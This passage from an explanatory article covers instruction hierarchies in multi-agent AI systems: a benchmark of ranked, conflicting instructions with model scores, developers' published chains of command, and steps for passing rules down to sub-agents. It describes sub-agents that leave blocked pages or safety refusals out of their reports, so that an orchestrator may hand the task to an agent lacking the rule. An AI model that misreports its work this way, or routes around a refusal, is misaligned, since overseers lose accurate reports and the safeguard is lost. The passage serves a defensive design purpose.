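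The hierarchy also has no equivalent of "indeterminate". If the refund amount is missing in F, an ordinary policy engine can return an error, but a model may request the amount, use an assumed one, or go ahead without it.

The order of authority can even be reversed. Suppose the refund sub-agent's file becomes its system message and the orchestrator's instructions arrive as a user message. A model that ranks the system message first will then give the sub-agent's file priority over the orchestrator's instructions. To avoid this, the harness should put the organisation's and workflow's rules in the system message too. But then the rules from all three levels have the same message role, and the model needs another way to rank them.

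### Twelve levels instead of three

Zhang and colleagues address this problem by giving each instruction a rank. Software puts each instruction inside a numbered tag, and the prompt begins with the rule that lower numbers take priority. If two conflicting instructions have the same number, the later one takes priority. In a second version, higher numbers take priority, and gaps between the numbers leave room for new levels. That would suit a tree of agents, where a new sub-agent may start in the middle of a task.

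The benchmark has 853 tasks. In 427 of them, a model writes a short Python program while following style instructions, some of which conflict. For example, one may require single quotes and another double quotes. Each of these coding tasks has 12 instructions with 12 different ranks, assigned at random. The other 426 tasks use prompts from 46 real-world agents, with added conflicts and up to seven ranks. A model passes a task only if it follows every instruction that should take precedence, and in the coding tasks the program must also work.

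Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7% of all tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. The other ten models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.5 and four sizes of Qwen 3.5. OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels, such as protecting a system prompt from a user.

The models score lower under the strict scoring than they would on single instructions. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 followed all six winning style instructions 67.9% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would have followed each instruction about 94% of the time, since 0.94⁶ is roughly 0.69. But even 94% is too low for a rule against admitting fault for injuries. The tests on agent prompts also contain some errors. A person reviewed 100 of the automatic checks and found that 81 matched the instruction they were meant to test.

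Accuracy fell as the number of levels and conflicts rose. The easiest version of the programming tasks had six levels and no conflicts, and the hardest had twelve levels and about ten conflicts. The model always had six winning instructions to follow. Between the two versions, accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 24.1 points for Sonnet 4.6. Because levels and conflicts increased together, their effects can't be separated.

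Models also reacted to details that shouldn't matter and wouldn't change the answer of a combining algorithm in ordinary software. Switching to the version where higher numbers win lowered GPT-5.4's score by 8.4 points and Opus 4.6's by 8.0. Slightly changing the numbers without changing their order altered the result on at least 8% of tasks for five of six models.

GPT-5.4's score on the programming tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at high reasoning effort. Newer models didn't beat the higher score: GPT-5.5 scored 53.9%, GPT-5.6-sol 52.5% and Opus 5 50.4%. The last two ran with more randomness than most of the others, which complicates the comparison. Models released since then may do better. But according to Zhang and colleagues, existing training assumes a few fixed roles, so it doesn't directly teach a model to handle ranks that a harness assigns during a task.

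Every conflict in this benchmark occurs within one message, and no agent delegates a task. A real sub-agent would have to rank its instructions correctly after handoffs had already weakened some of them.

### The developers' published rules

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the "Chain of Command" its models should follow when instructions from the company, developers and users conflict. OpenAI sets some rules that developers and users can't override. Zhang and colleagues list five levels of authority in the specification: root, system, developer, user and guideline. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the specification.

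Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of "principal", meaning those whose instructions Claude should give weight to. Anthropic has the highest authority, followed by operators and then users. Operators build applications with Claude and can change its default behaviour and restrict what it does. Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as intended.

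These categories separate the AI developer from the company and the company from its users, but they don't rank the people who write rules within the company. The people who wrote O1, W1 and S1 are all developers in OpenAI's terms and operators in Anthropic's. A company that wants O1 to outrank S3 therefore has to say so in the prompt or, better, enforce O1 in software.

The harness also needs to assign a role to messages between agents. An orchestrator may direct its sub-agent, but its message shouldn't outrank the organisation's rules just because it arrives last. A sub-agent's report should rank lower, at the same level as a tool's output. If a sub-agent reports that a supervisor approved a $900 refund, the orchestrator should treat this as information to check, not as permission to pay.

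Reports can also leave out facts that the parent needs. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), an orchestrator asks a sub-agent to find growth figures on the World Bank's website. The site's policy on automated access stops the sub-agent from opening a page, but the sub-agent doesn't report this, so the orchestrator keeps sending similar requests. A sub-agent could also fail to report that it refused a task under a safety rule, and the orchestrator might then give the task to another sub-agent that lacks the rule.

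### Passing written rules down

A company can reduce these losses with the following steps.

1. Move every part of a rule that software can check out of the prompt. No program can reliably recognise every admission of fault, but the mail gateway can hold all letters in cases marked as injuries until the legal team's reply is on file. In Claude Code, the company can also leave the letter writer without a tool for sending mail. In OpenAI's multi-agent service, currently in beta, sub-agents share the available tools, so there the company should put the limit in the mail service.

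2. Write down what remains in a fixed form: the forbidden action, the condition that would permit it, who can confirm the condition, and what to do meanwhile. Include the source. For the heater case, the text could be:

> Organisation rule 12. Do not discuss fault for an injury until the legal team has replied. Only the legal team can lift this rule. Meanwhile, apologise for the inconvenience and refer questions about fault to them.

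3. Have the harness copy this text into every sub-agent's system message and restore it after each compaction. The parent can explain how the rule applies to the current task, but its explanation shouldn't replace the original.

4. State which rules a child may tighten. For most prohibitions, one sentence will do: "If a lower-level rule is stricter, follow the stricter rule." This protects S4 from a model that would otherwise favour W3. If a child may also make exceptions, name them and give their limits, because a general permission to "use judgement" could cancel the rule.

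5. Require each sub-agent to report the rules that stopped it and any conditions still unmet. The harness should attach that list to the report unchanged, so that the parent can't lose it while summarising.

6. Test every depth at which the company lets agents run, including after several compactions. First check whether the full rule is in the agent's prompt, then give the agent a task that tempts it to break the rule. A missing rule points to the harness or the parent, while a rule that is present but ignored points to the model or the wording.

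The last step also needs a comparison without the rule. Chen's models took the forbidden action in 47% of runs when nobody had stated a rule, so they would have appeared to comply in the other 53%. The step needs many runs too. An agent that breaks a rule 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The company should repeat the tests when it changes the model, the summarising prompt or the depth of the tree.
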